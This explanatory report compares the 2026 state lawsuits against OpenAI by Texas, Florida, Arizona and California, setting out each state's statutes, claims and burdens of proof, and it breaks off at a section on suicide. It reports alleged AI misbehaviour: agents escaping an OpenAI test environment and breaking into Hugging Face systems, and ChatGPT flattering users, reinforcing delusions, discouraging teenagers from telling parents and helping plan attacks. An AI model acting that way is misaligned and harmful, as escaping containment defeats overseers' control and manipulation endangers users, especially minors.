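# Texas's lawsuit against OpenAI compared with those of Florida, Arizona and California (2026)

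## Which states have sued OpenAI in 2026, and how are the suits related?

On 23 October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, filed the suit in the district court of Collin County (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). He alleges that the company deceived Texans about how safe ChatGPT is and broke a state law on children's use of online services. Texas was the tenth state to sue OpenAI that year. Florida sued first, on 1 June, and Arizona and seven other states filed on 14 October. California followed on 16 November with a rather different case, about AI models that got out of OpenAI's test environments.

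OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still heads what is now a group of for-profit companies. Its main consumer product, ChatGPT, is a chatbot that responds to what users type, say or show it. According to the October lawsuits, ChatGPT holds nearly half of the American chatbot market (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

### What it means for a state to sue

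A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer and can sue companies in the state's name. Most of the suits against OpenAI rest mainly on consumer protection statutes, which are state laws against unfair or deceptive business conduct. An attorney general who enforces such a law represents the public. Florida, for instance, pleads that its case "serves the public interest", and it does not need an injured customer as a co-plaintiff.

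OpenAI also faces many private suits, which work differently. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted five new ones in the same two days of October as the eight states' filings. One is a proposed class action for a mother and her two children over the collection of children's data, and the other four concern individuals whose lawyers allege that OpenAI's products harmed them. Private plaintiffs typically want compensation for what happened to them, and a settlement ends their case even if the company doesn't change how it treats other people.

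A state usually asks for two other things. The first is a civil penalty, which the company pays to the state for each violation of a statute, whether or not anyone proves a loss. Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation of its consumer protection statute, so a court that found a thousand violations could award up to $10 million. The second is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A temporary injunction lasts while the case runs, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. Texas has asked for both, and for a jury trial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

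All of these suits are civil, so the state normally has only to show that its case is more likely true than not, and the most it can win is money and court orders. To obtain a criminal conviction, a prosecutor would have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Florida is also investigating OpenAI criminally. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened that investigation in April 2026 over the shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which a gunman killed two people. Uthmeier said in the press release on the civil suit that the criminal investigation followed a review of the gunman's ChatGPT logs and was still going on.

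A civil case opens with a complaint, which Texas and Iowa call a petition. In it the plaintiff sets out what it believes happened, which laws it believes the defendant broke, and what it wants the court to do. It is one side's account, written before the other side has answered. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state claims "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which means it thinks the allegations are true but cannot vouch for them first-hand. California pleads its factual allegations on information and belief too. This is routine and no sign of a weak case. OpenAI's advertisements are easy to check, but the states have yet to prove most of what they allege about what its executives knew or decided in private.

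### From June to November

Attorney General Uthmeier filed Florida's complaint on 1 June in Highlands County, in the state's Tenth Judicial Circuit (case number 2026-CA-000295). Miami Herald's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* reports that no state had sued the company before. At his press conference, Uthmeier accused OpenAI of "endangering our kids and deceiving parents", quoted in Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026).

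Eleven days later, on Friday 12 June, a much larger group of state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, but did not sue. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the documents requested, which cover advertising, how the company keeps users engaged, health data, minors and older people, and "model sycophancy", the tendency of a chatbot to flatter and agree with its user. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 states were involved and that OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public.

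*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, describes the established pattern for multistate investigations of this kind. One attorney general leads, the states share what they learn, and a single subpoena produces one body of evidence for all of them. A subpoena does not commit any state to sue, and most of the 42 states had not sued by early December.

In July, AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman about it on 3 August, counting OpenAI among those who "prioritize profits over Americans and their safety". Texas and Florida signed, as did six of the eight states that would sue in October, all but Arizona and West Virginia. California did not sign. The signatories demanded that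 OpenAI stop the tests until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Alabama, which also signed, sent OpenAI its own subpoena that month to find out whether the company had violated the state's consumer protection laws.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia then filed suits on 14 October. Texas filed nine days later, on 23 October. Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time.

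California was last. Rob Bonta, its attorney general, filed in San Francisco on Monday 16 November and told readers of his newsletter that he was suing OpenAI "for failing to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No twelfth state is known to have sued by early December. (British Columbia has, in federal court in San Francisco and over a school shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, but that is a Canadian province and has none of the powers of a state attorney general.)

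| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Attorney general | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Circuit Court, Highlands County | James Uthmeier | Republican |
| Arizona | 14 October | Superior Court, Maricopa County | Kris Mayes | Democrat |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | 14 October | A county-level state court in each | Seven, one per state | Republican |
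| Texas | 23 October | District Court, Collin County | Ken Paxton | Republican |
| California | 16 November | Superior Court, San Francisco | Rob Bonta | Democrat |

### Texas and Florida: the same lawyer and much of the same text

Of the four suits compared here, those of Texas and Florida are the most closely tied. Both states hired Ashley Keller, a private lawyer, to work alongside the attorney general's staff. His firm, Keller Postman, supplied three of the lawyers on Florida's complaint. In Texas he appears with Tony Buzbee, who represented Paxton during the 2023 impeachment proceedings. Klibanoff notes that Paxton uses private lawyers in much of his prominent technology litigation.

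The Florida and Texas complaints share authorship, and some of their sentences are nearly identical. In June the Florida Attorney General attributed OpenAI's rise to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)". The Texas version, which Smalley quotes in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026), has "(including Texans)" instead. Florida complains of the "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world", and Texas of its careless introduction "to Texas and the world". Both states allege that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages" and that minors have become addicted to "a tool that feigns human compassion".

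The text was revised between Florida's suit in June and Texas's in October. Florida wrote that OpenAI's value grew from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years, while Texas gave the same starting figure but an end point of over $1.4 trillion. Texas also changed misrepresentations "about ChatGPT" to misrepresentations about the defendants' "artificial intelligence products". The broader phrase may be deliberate, since Texas also wants a say over models that OpenAI has not yet released. Florida opens with "Not so." and a footnote to OpenAI's page on parental controls, whereas Texas opens with a 2015 remark attributed to Altman, that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there will be great companies in the meantime.

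The Texas and Florida suits differ more in their legal claims than in their narratives. Florida brings ten claims, including gross negligence and public nuisance. Paxton's office took over an existing narrative but brought only two claims, both under state statutes.

Such borrowing is ordinary practice and has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. But a charge that appears in the same words in both complaints is only weak evidence that the two states investigated separately and reached the same view. Florida does plead that it investigated what it alleges, as its statute requires. To identify anything Texas found itself, a reader has to look at the passages that do not appear in Florida's complaint.

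### Arizona and the seven Republican states

The eight-state suits are more closely related. Nagle calls them coordinated in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (2026), and Bernard and Hendrix found that they share counsel and contain large identical passages. Four of the attorneys general announced their suits together at the Iowa Capitol: Brenna Bird of Iowa, Kris Kobach of Kansas, Mike Hilgers of Nebraska and JB McCuskey of West Virginia. Opsahl reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) that Bird quoted Altman's recent remark that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology, and replied that "we refuse to accept that".

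Arizona's Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general. She announced her suit from Phoenix in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. But her complaint is part of the joint effort, and it makes broadly the same allegation as the other seven, that OpenAI told parents and the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not.

The eight states' complaints differ in places. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Montana adds a claim under its state privacy law. Each attorney general is enforcing his or her own state's statute, and each sued in a court in that state instead of looking for a way to file jointly. Arizona's case is in Maricopa County. The others are in Faulkner County, Arkansas (case number 23CV-26-2984); Ada County, Idaho; Polk County, Iowa; Shawnee County, Kansas; Lewis and Clark County, Montana;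 Buffalo County, Nebraska; and Mason County, West Virginia.

OpenAI spokespeople responded to the October suits, first the eight filings and then the Texas one, by telling reporters that the company wants to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry."

### California on its own

California Attorney General Bonta sued on his own. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight other lawyers, all from his department, and no private firm. Before suing, he sent OpenAI his own subpoenas, and he alleges that the company provided little more than public information and redacted messages in response. The complaint does not name Altman as a defendant.

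California's suit also differs in subject. Florida, Texas and the eight states write mainly about people who talk to ChatGPT. California's whole complaint is about what OpenAI's experimental agents did to other people's computers in the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. Some of those computers belonged to people who had never used an OpenAI product. The eight states also mention the break-in, but as one item in a long list.

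### Eleven courts

OpenAI therefore has to answer eleven state governments in eleven courts. California's judges could gather many of the private suits against the company into one coordinated proceeding because those suits were all in California courts. No comparable procedure exists for cases spread over the courts of different states. Federal courts can handle related cases from around the country together, but only if the cases are already in federal court. Florida has tried to keep its case out of federal court by pleading that it sues "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaiming any federal claim that someone might read into its complaint.

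A ruling in Highlands County, Florida, will therefore not bind a judge in Collin County, Texas, even on an allegation that appears almost word for word in both lawsuits. OpenAI could get that allegation dismissed in one state and still have to go to trial on it in the other.

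## Which laws do the states rely on, and what must each prove?

Each court will apply its own state's law, so an allegation made in several complaints must meet several legal tests. All four states accuse OpenAI of misleading people, and each has a general statute that lets its attorney general sue over misleading statements without showing that anyone believed them. Texas and Florida also make other claims, most of which are harder to prove.

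### Texas's deception claim

*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* (Kite, 2026) summarises Texas's two claims as deceptive safety marketing and failure to protect young users. The marketing claim relies on the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general law against deceiving consumers.

The Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act forbids "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade or commerce. The attorney general can sue over any such practice when a suit is in the public interest (Bracewell and Syed, 2026, *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*). Texas therefore has to show that OpenAI said or did something in the course of business that was false or likely to mislead. Texas courts judge whether something is misleading by its likely effect on an ordinary person, even an ignorant or gullible one. To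 win under the general ban, Texas doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, but it does have to prove knowledge or intent for some of the specific practices the statute lists.

A customer who sues under the DTPA has to prove more than the state does. The customer must identify a practice on the statute's list and show that they relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Texas maintains that none of these requirements apply to the state. In its November 2025 petition against the gaming platform Roblox, it wrote that it "is not required to allege injuries" when it seeks civil penalties. Under the state's reading, it also does not have to show that a statement reached a consumer. Its evidence against Roblox included a 2009 blog post and a 2013 interview with *Wired*. If that reading is right, Texas could use almost anything OpenAI's executives have said publicly about safety,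 even if no Texan heard it.

Bracewell and Syed, whose law firm defended Google against Texas, call the interpretation expansive. TikTok is contesting part of it in court. The DTPA defines a consumer as someone who "seeks or acquires by purchase or lease, any goods or services", and TikTok argues that people who use a free app neither purchase nor lease anything. On 8 January 2026 an intermediate appeals court refused to step in for TikTok before trial. Such a refusal usually leaves the legal question open, and the Texas Supreme Court had not considered it when Bracewell and Syed wrote in February.

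TikTok's argument matters to OpenAI because ChatGPT has a free version, but it would not end the case. Texas can reply that the general ban doesn't mention consumers and that OpenAI also sells subscriptions. Courts have rarely tested how far the state's reading extends, because large defendants tend to settle. Meta settled in 2024 and Google in 2025, for more than $1.3 billion each.

Texas must also show that it is suing in a proper court. In January 2025, Google persuaded a Texas appeals court that statements its employees had directed from outside the state did not give Texas courts jurisdiction over the company. TikTok had its case moved from Galveston County to Travis County by arguing that having users in Galveston was not enough to justify a suit there. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could try both arguments in Collin County.

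Texas alleges that OpenAI deceived users about ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny quotes the state's allegations that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", and presents itself as having human emotions to win users' trust. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers and offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age verification.

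These phrases describe a type of falsehood. The Florida Attorney General's complaint uses the same phrases but is more specific about what OpenAI actually said. It cites a LinkedIn post saying "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a web page calling safety "core to our mission". It also cites advertisements in which families use ChatGPT to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business, social media posts about managing one's health, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida objects that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI can answer that a notice in the chat window discloses this, although someone who has seen only the advertisements won't have read it.

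Texas's complaint shares phrases about reliability, self-harm and human emotions with Florida's, but Florida's complaint lists them as *unfair* practices, which Florida's statute bans separately from deceptive ones. The DTPA's general ban covers only what is false, misleading or deceptive, so Texas can't win this claim just by showing that ChatGPT is a bad product for children. A missing age check is not a false statement, and Texas would have to connect it to something OpenAI said or implied, such as the line about teens. Texas could also argue that OpenAI deceived people by staying silent, but the DTPA's list covers silence only where the seller knew the information and withheld it to draw the customer into a transaction.

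### Texas's claim under the SCOPE Act

Texas's other claim partly avoids that difficulty because the state needs to show only that OpenAI failed to carry out a duty, not that it made a misleading statement. The claim relies on the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act, or SCOPE Act, which puts duties on some online services used by minors. It took effect in September 2024 as chapter 509 of the Texas *Business and Commerce Code*. Any breach of the chapter counts as a deceptive practice under the DTPA. Only the attorney general's consumer protection division can bring that kind of case, though parents can ask a court for an injunction or for a declaration of their rights.

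It alleges three main failures, some of which fit the Act better than others. The first concerns age. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas complains that ChatGPT's free version lacks any "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism", and that the paid version "nominally asks users to provide their age" without checking the answer. But the Act only requires a service to have people register their age before they create an account, unless more than a third of its material is obscene or harmful to minors, in which case it must also verify their age. If OpenAI asks paying users how old they are, it is doing roughly what the registration rule requires. The rule doesn't apply when people use the free version without an account. Florida alleges that children who open accounts can enter a false date of birth, which implies that OpenAI asks for one.

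Texas has a stronger claim about parental verification. When someone seeks to act on a service as a minor's parent, the Act requires the service to verify that person's identity and relationship to the minor by a commercially reasonable method. Texas alleges that OpenAI neither requests nor verifies this information. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, link a parent's account to a child's. If the Act applies to ChatGPT and any adult can link an account without a check, OpenAI appears to be in breach.

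Texas's remaining allegation is that OpenAI doesn't give verified parents the tools the Act requires. Parents must be able to control a child's privacy and account settings, and to monitor and limit the child's time on the service. A service may not share or sell a minor's personal information unless a verified parent allows it, and Texas complains in particular that parents have no tool for limiting this. Parents also have a right to review and delete this information. Florida alleges that ChatGPT gives parents no way to see what information a child has provided. If that is true and the Texas Act applies, it would breach the right to review.

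Most of these duties apply only to a "known minor", meaning someone who has registered as under 18 or whose parent has told the service they are. The Act therefore gives the least protection to children whose use of ChatGPT is hardest to detect, such as a 12-year-old who claims to be 25 and whose parent hasn't told the service their real age, or a child who never opens an account.

### Does the SCOPE Act cover a chatbot?

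All this assumes that ChatGPT is the kind of service the Act regulates, and it may well not be. Section 509.002 limits almost the whole chapter to a service that meets three conditions together:

- it connects users so that they can "socially interact with other users";
- it lets a user create a public or semi-public profile for signing in and using the service;
- it lets users create or post content that other users can view, for instance on a message board, in a chat room or in a main feed.

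A private conversation with ChatGPT meets none of them, because the user is talking to software, no other user can read the exchange, and the account isn't a public profile.

ChatGPT has features besides private conversation, though. Users can share a link to a conversation, and in November 2025 OpenAI introduced group chats, in which several people, each with a name and photo, talk to one another and to ChatGPT. Texas could build an argument on these features, because the conditions concern what a service *allows* users to do and don't mention its main purpose. On a literal reading, a chatbot company that adds a group chat with profiles might bring its whole service under the Act.

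OpenAI would have a good argument that ChatGPT is exempt. The Act exempts a service that mainly provides news, sports, commerce or content "primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider", if chat, comments and similar functions are incidental to it. OpenAI could say that its model generates ChatGPT's answers and that group chats are a minor extra. Texas would find this awkward to deny, since it argues in much of its case that OpenAI is responsible for ChatGPT's answers. Texas could still argue that chat is ChatGPT's whole purpose and so can't be "incidental", but the exemption seems to refer to chat between users. A court could also apply the Act to group chats alone.

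Texas's past use of the Act gives its case only modest support. Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reports that Texas combined the same two statutes in a suit against Snap, also in Collin County, but users plainly interact with each other on Snapchat. The nearest precedent is the Texas Attorney General's Office invoking the Act when it announced investigations into the chatbot company Character.AI and fourteen others, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Opening an investigation does not settle what a statute covers, and Character.AI is more like a social network than ChatGPT is, because its users can publish characters for others to talk to.

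No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act covers chatbots. On the text alone, Texas's claim looks weak unless the state can use the group features to support it.

### The federal rulings on the SCOPE Act

Federal judges have blocked parts of the Act in cases about social media. Two trade associations whose members include Google, Meta and X challenged it in July 2024. On 30 August, two days before the Act took effect, a federal district court in Texas blocked the duty to monitor and filter content. That duty requires services to have a strategy for keeping known minors away from sexual material and from content that promotes harms such as suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse.

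A student group, a 16-year-old, an advertising agency and a man who posts about bipolar disorder brought a second challenge. In February 2025 the same court blocked the filtering duty in their case too, along with two restrictions on advertising to minors and the age-verification rule for services with a lot of sexual material. It refused to block the age-registration requirement because the challengers had not shown that merely registering an age stopped anyone from speaking.

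The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, undid much of this on 24 July 2026. Judge Douglas (2026), who wrote the opinion, held that the student group and its allies had no standing to challenge the filtering and advertising rules. The Act regulates platforms rather than these users, and they had not shown that any platform was likely to remove their posts because of it. Their challenge to age verification failed because the Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas rule for pornographic websites in 2025.

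The trade associations kept their win on the filtering duty. Douglas held that Section 230 preempts the duty, meaning that the federal law overrides the conflicting state requirement. Section 230 protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's content. Texas had argued that it was only imposing a duty of its own and not punishing anyone for harmful posts. The court answered that a company could comply only by monitoring and removing what others had posted, which is a publisher's work. For the same reason, it kept the block on a related duty to stop recommendation algorithms from undermining the filter.

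According to Texas Policy Research's *Fifth Circuit Blocks Key SCOPE Act Provision*, the ruling did not invalidate the whole Act or decide the free-speech questions. The block on filtering is only temporary. On 28 August, Texas asked the appeals court to revisit the decision on the ground that the Act regulates the companies' "own speech and expressive products", according to MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). No answer from the court had been found by early December.

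The rulings affect the OpenAI case less than they might seem to, because no court has blocked the duties on age registration, parental verification and parental tools. Texas is already enforcing other unblocked parts of the Act against TikTok. It can't currently enforce the filtering duty, the one part of the Act that deals directly with material about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote Douglas's passing description of the Act as a law that "regulates social media websites", though she was not deciding a case about chatbots and her description doesn't bind a Texas state judge.

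### Florida's ten counts

Florida relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) for four of its ten counts. For the other six, it relies mainly on older law that judges have developed in cases about accidents, defective goods and fraud.

| Count | Claim | What Florida must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices (FDUTPA) | Conduct that offends public policy and is immoral, oppressive or substantially injurious to consumers |
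| 2 | Unconscionable practices (FDUTPA) | Consumers with no meaningful choice, and terms that unreasonably favour OpenAI |
| 3 | Deceptive practices (FDUTPA) | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to his or her detriment |
| 4 | Unfair practices through breach of a federal privacy law (FDUTPA) | Collection of data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent |
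| 5 | Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused |
| 6 | Gross negligence | The same, with conscious disregard for people's lives or safety |
| 7 | Strict liability: design defect | An unreasonably dangerous design that caused harm |
| 8 | Strict liability: failure to warn | Inadequate warnings that caused harm |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement on an important matter, made knowingly, that people relied on and suffered from |
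| 10 | Public nuisance | An unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public |

Florida's FDUTPA covers more conduct than Texas's DTPA because it bans unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. Florida can therefore challenge the lack of age checks without linking it to an advertisement. It must show that the injury to consumers was substantial, that they couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and that the benefits of the practice didn't outweigh it, which OpenAI will no doubt dispute.

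Florida also has a stronger position on free users. FDUTPA covers goods and services provided "by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the Florida Attorney General pleads that people give OpenAI valuable data in exchange for ChatGPT even when they pay no money. TikTok's argument about who counts as a consumer would be hard to make in Florida.

The unconscionability count is less convincing. Florida cites a test from contract law that has two parts, and it must satisfy both. One part concerns choice, and Florida argues that people, including children, must accept OpenAI's terms of use as written or go without the service. The other part concerns terms that unreasonably favour one side. Here Florida complains of misleading safety claims and missing safety features, neither of which is a contract term.

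Florida's Count 4 is the counterpart of Texas's SCOPE claim. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to online services directed at children under 13, and to services with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting personal information from a child. Florida says it isn't enforcing COPPA itself but treating a breach of it as an unfair practice under Florida law. COPPA covers services whether or not their users interact, so Florida avoids the problem that section 509.002 causes for Texas. Florida's difficulty is proving actual knowledge. It argues that OpenAI must know because the press has widely reported children's use of chatbots, but knowing that some users are under 13 isn't obviously the same as knowing that a particular user is.

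### What product liability adds, and what it costs

Counts 5 to 8 concern how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, tested it and warned people about it, so they don't depend on its advertising. Under strict liability, Florida must show either that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the dangers of its design outweighed the benefits and a reasonable alternative existed. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

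The product claims also cover people whom a deception claim mostly leaves out, such as the victims of the Florida State University shooting. They were not misled by a LinkedIn post, but a product claim doesn't require them to have even heard of ChatGPT. Florida can also ask for damages on these counts, and it reserves the right to seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

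For its product claims, Florida must prove that somebody suffered harm and that the defect was a substantial cause of it. A deception claim requires only that a statement was likely to mislead. Florida alleges, for example, that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busy and explained how to operate his handgun. Even if a jury accepts this, it must still decide whether those answers contributed substantially to the deaths. OpenAI can argue that the gunman had already made up his mind and could have found the same facts elsewhere, and that his own crime was the real cause. Florida's broader claims, that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers, need different evidence, about the product's effects on a population.

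Victims and their families normally bring such cases themselves, and many are doing so. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives an unofficial count of around 80 American lawsuits against OpenAI by states or over personal harm as of mid-October. Florida alleges damage to "the State of Florida and its citizens", so it will have to explain which losses belong to the state and which to people who can sue for themselves.

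Florida must also establish that ChatGPT is legally a "product"; its complaint simply pleads that it is. Courts developed strict liability for physical goods and have often declined to extend it to ideas or information. A federal judge in Florida gave some support to treating chatbots as products in May 2025, when she let product claims against Character.AI proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. That distinction may be hard to apply to ChatGPT. A missing age check would be a defect in the app, but if ChatGPT gave an answer that encouraged self-harm, Florida would call the answer the result of a defective design, while OpenAI could call it expression.

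Florida's proposed alternative design is vague. The state suggests a chatbot "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint". It also suggests that OpenAI should have listened to its own scientists and kept its safety teams, which may be sound advice but doesn't specify how the chatbot should be designed. At trial, the state would presumably need an expert who can describe a workable chatbot that would have answered differently in the cases at issue.

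The gross negligence count depends on what OpenAI's leaders knew. Florida alleges that they ignored warnings from the company's own scientists and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o in 2024 without sufficient safety review. The fraud count is the hardest of the ten to prove, because fraud normally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false and that listeners relied on it. Florida bases this count on the line about keeping teens safe by default. But it pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was not safe for teenagers, and "should have known" describes carelessness, not knowledge. It also pleads that Florida consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances, but identifies no such consumer in that count. The deceptive-practices count covers the same line and requires Florida to prove far less, so the fraud count seems unlikely to succeed if that one fails.

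### Arizona and California

Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act prohibits deception, misrepresentation and unfair practices in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise, which includes services, "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Under that wording, the state doesn't have to prove reliance or loss, whereas Texas has to argue the point. A private customer in Arizona must prove both. Arizona courts have asked whether the least sophisticated reader would be misled, which is a lower bar than Florida's test, based on a consumer acting reasonably.

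The Act also covers omissions, for which Arizona must show that the company concealed or left out a material fact and intended others to rely on the omission. Civil penalties require a wilful violation, but in Arizona, as in Florida, a company acts wilfully if it should have known that it was breaking the law. Because the Act bans unfair practices too, Arizona, like Florida, can challenge ChatGPT's design without relying on any particular statement.

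California's case needs a different approach because its facts have little to do with ChatGPT's users. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The claim that OpenAI misled the public falls under the state's consumer protection statutes, while the claim that it endangered the public suggests public nuisance, which Florida also pleads.

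Bonta asks for civil penalties, which in a California case of this type are usually based on the Unfair Competition Law. It covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and any one of the three is enough. A practice is *unlawful* if it breaks almost any other law, so the attorney general can bring a civil claim over a breach of, say, a computer-crime law. *Unfair* is looser, and California courts have used more than one test for it, some of which weigh the harm against the reasons for the practice. *Fraudulent* means only that members of the public are likely to be deceived. The attorney general need not prove intent, reliance or loss, whereas private plaintiffs must have lost money or property.

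California's False Advertising Law is narrower. It applies to statements a company makes to sell goods or services that it knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. A remark about laboratory security would fall under it only if OpenAI made the remark to sell its goods or services. The Unfair Competition Law suits Bonta's facts better, because a test that endangers other people's computers can be an unlawful or unfair business practice even if OpenAI said nothing about it.

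### "Built with safety in mind"

If OpenAI tells the public it built ChatGPT with safety in mind, can a state sue over that statement, or is it puffery, a seller's vague praise that no sensible buyer takes as fact?

Texas courts look at how specific a statement is, whether it concerns the past and present or the future, and how much more the seller knows than the buyer. In *Autohaus v. Aguilar* (1990), a Texas appeals court held that a salesman was only puffing when he called a Mercedes the best engineered car in the world. "Built with safety in mind" is about as vague, but it concerns something that has already happened, and OpenAI knows far more than its customers about how it tested ChatGPT. Texas has pursued similar language before, in its case against Roblox, which includes the company's description of itself as "a safe, moderated place". Bracewell and Syed warn that the word "safe"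 could create liability even when a company means it as a statement of its priorities.

The vagueness also makes the sentence difficult to prove false. According to the Florida Attorney General, OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation when it needed months, in order to launch a day before Google released a competing model. If so, OpenAI tested too little, but a company can have safety in mind and still test badly. To win on this sentence alone, a state would probably need evidence that people at OpenAI regarded the safety work as a formality, or that the sentence conveyed something more definite to its audience, such as that the company had completed its usual tests. The claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" is much easier to challenge, because a court can find out what the default settings are and what they do.

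On the deception count, Florida would have to show that a reasonable consumer would take the slogan as a promise of adequate testing and be worse off for believing it. On the fraud count, it would have to prove that OpenAI knew the slogan was false and that people chose ChatGPT because of it. The slogan matters little to the product claims, except as evidence of how safe ordinary people expected ChatGPT to be.

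Arizona has a somewhat better chance with the slogan "built with safety in mind". An unsophisticated reader might well take it to mean "safe", and a parent might take it to mean "safe for my child". Arizona could also focus on what OpenAI left out. If the company knew of a serious danger, praised its own attention to safety and didn't mention the danger so that people would keep using ChatGPT, the omission could be the violation, even if the slogan is vague.

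California courts draw a similar line between puffery and fact. In *Consumer Advocates v. Echostar* (2003), an appeals court treated a satellite company's claim of a "crystal clear" picture as puffery, but not its promises about the number of channels and the length of the on-screen programme guide. Bonta's bigger problem would be relevance, because a slogan about ChatGPT doesn't describe how OpenAI contains its experimental agents. A statement that OpenAI tests its models in secure, closely monitored environments would suit his case much better, since the Hugging Face break-in would be direct evidence against that statement.

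## What harms to users do Texas, Florida and Arizona allege, and how good is the evidence?

Texas, Florida and Arizona describe suicides, shootings and lonely teenagers to help show that OpenAI's assurances about safety were false. A state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT hurt anyone to sue over deception, but Florida also needs these cases for its product claims, which do require an injury.

The evidence is much better for some of the states' claims than for others. Evidence that ChatGPT can respond dangerously to a person in distress does not show that its responses caused that person's death. To show that OpenAI knew of the danger and hid it, a state needs different evidence, mostly from inside the company.

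### Which state alleges what

| Alleged harm | Texas | Florida | Arizona, as reported of the eight-state suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | Yes, with several named cases | Yes |
| Help with violence | Yes, citing two shootings | Yes, citing the same two and other attacks | Yes |
| Dangerous medical or drug advice | Yes, citing one death | Yes, citing the same death and an experiment | Yes |
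| Emotional dependence and delusion | Addicted minors and feigned emotion | The same, and delusions in adults | Feigned friendship and reinforced delusions |
| Loss of critical thinking | Yes | Yes, citing several studies | Not reported |
| Collection of children's data | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT urges teenagers to share personal information |

Texas and Florida allege almost the same harms because their complaints share so much text. Both also allege that "professionals have suffered public humiliation", a phrase Klibanoff quotes from Paxton's press release. Florida's examples are lawyers whom courts fined, in one case $10,000, for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had made up.

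Arizona puts more weight than Texas and Florida on how ChatGPT affects teenagers' other relationships. It alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and at times discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Texas and Florida complain mainly that OpenAI gives parents too few tools. Better tools might not be enough if Arizona is right, because ChatGPT's own responses can undermine parents.

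According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the newsletter Platformer, Arizona and the seven states that sued with it allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that users would trust it. They say OpenAI then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks.

### Suicide and self-harm

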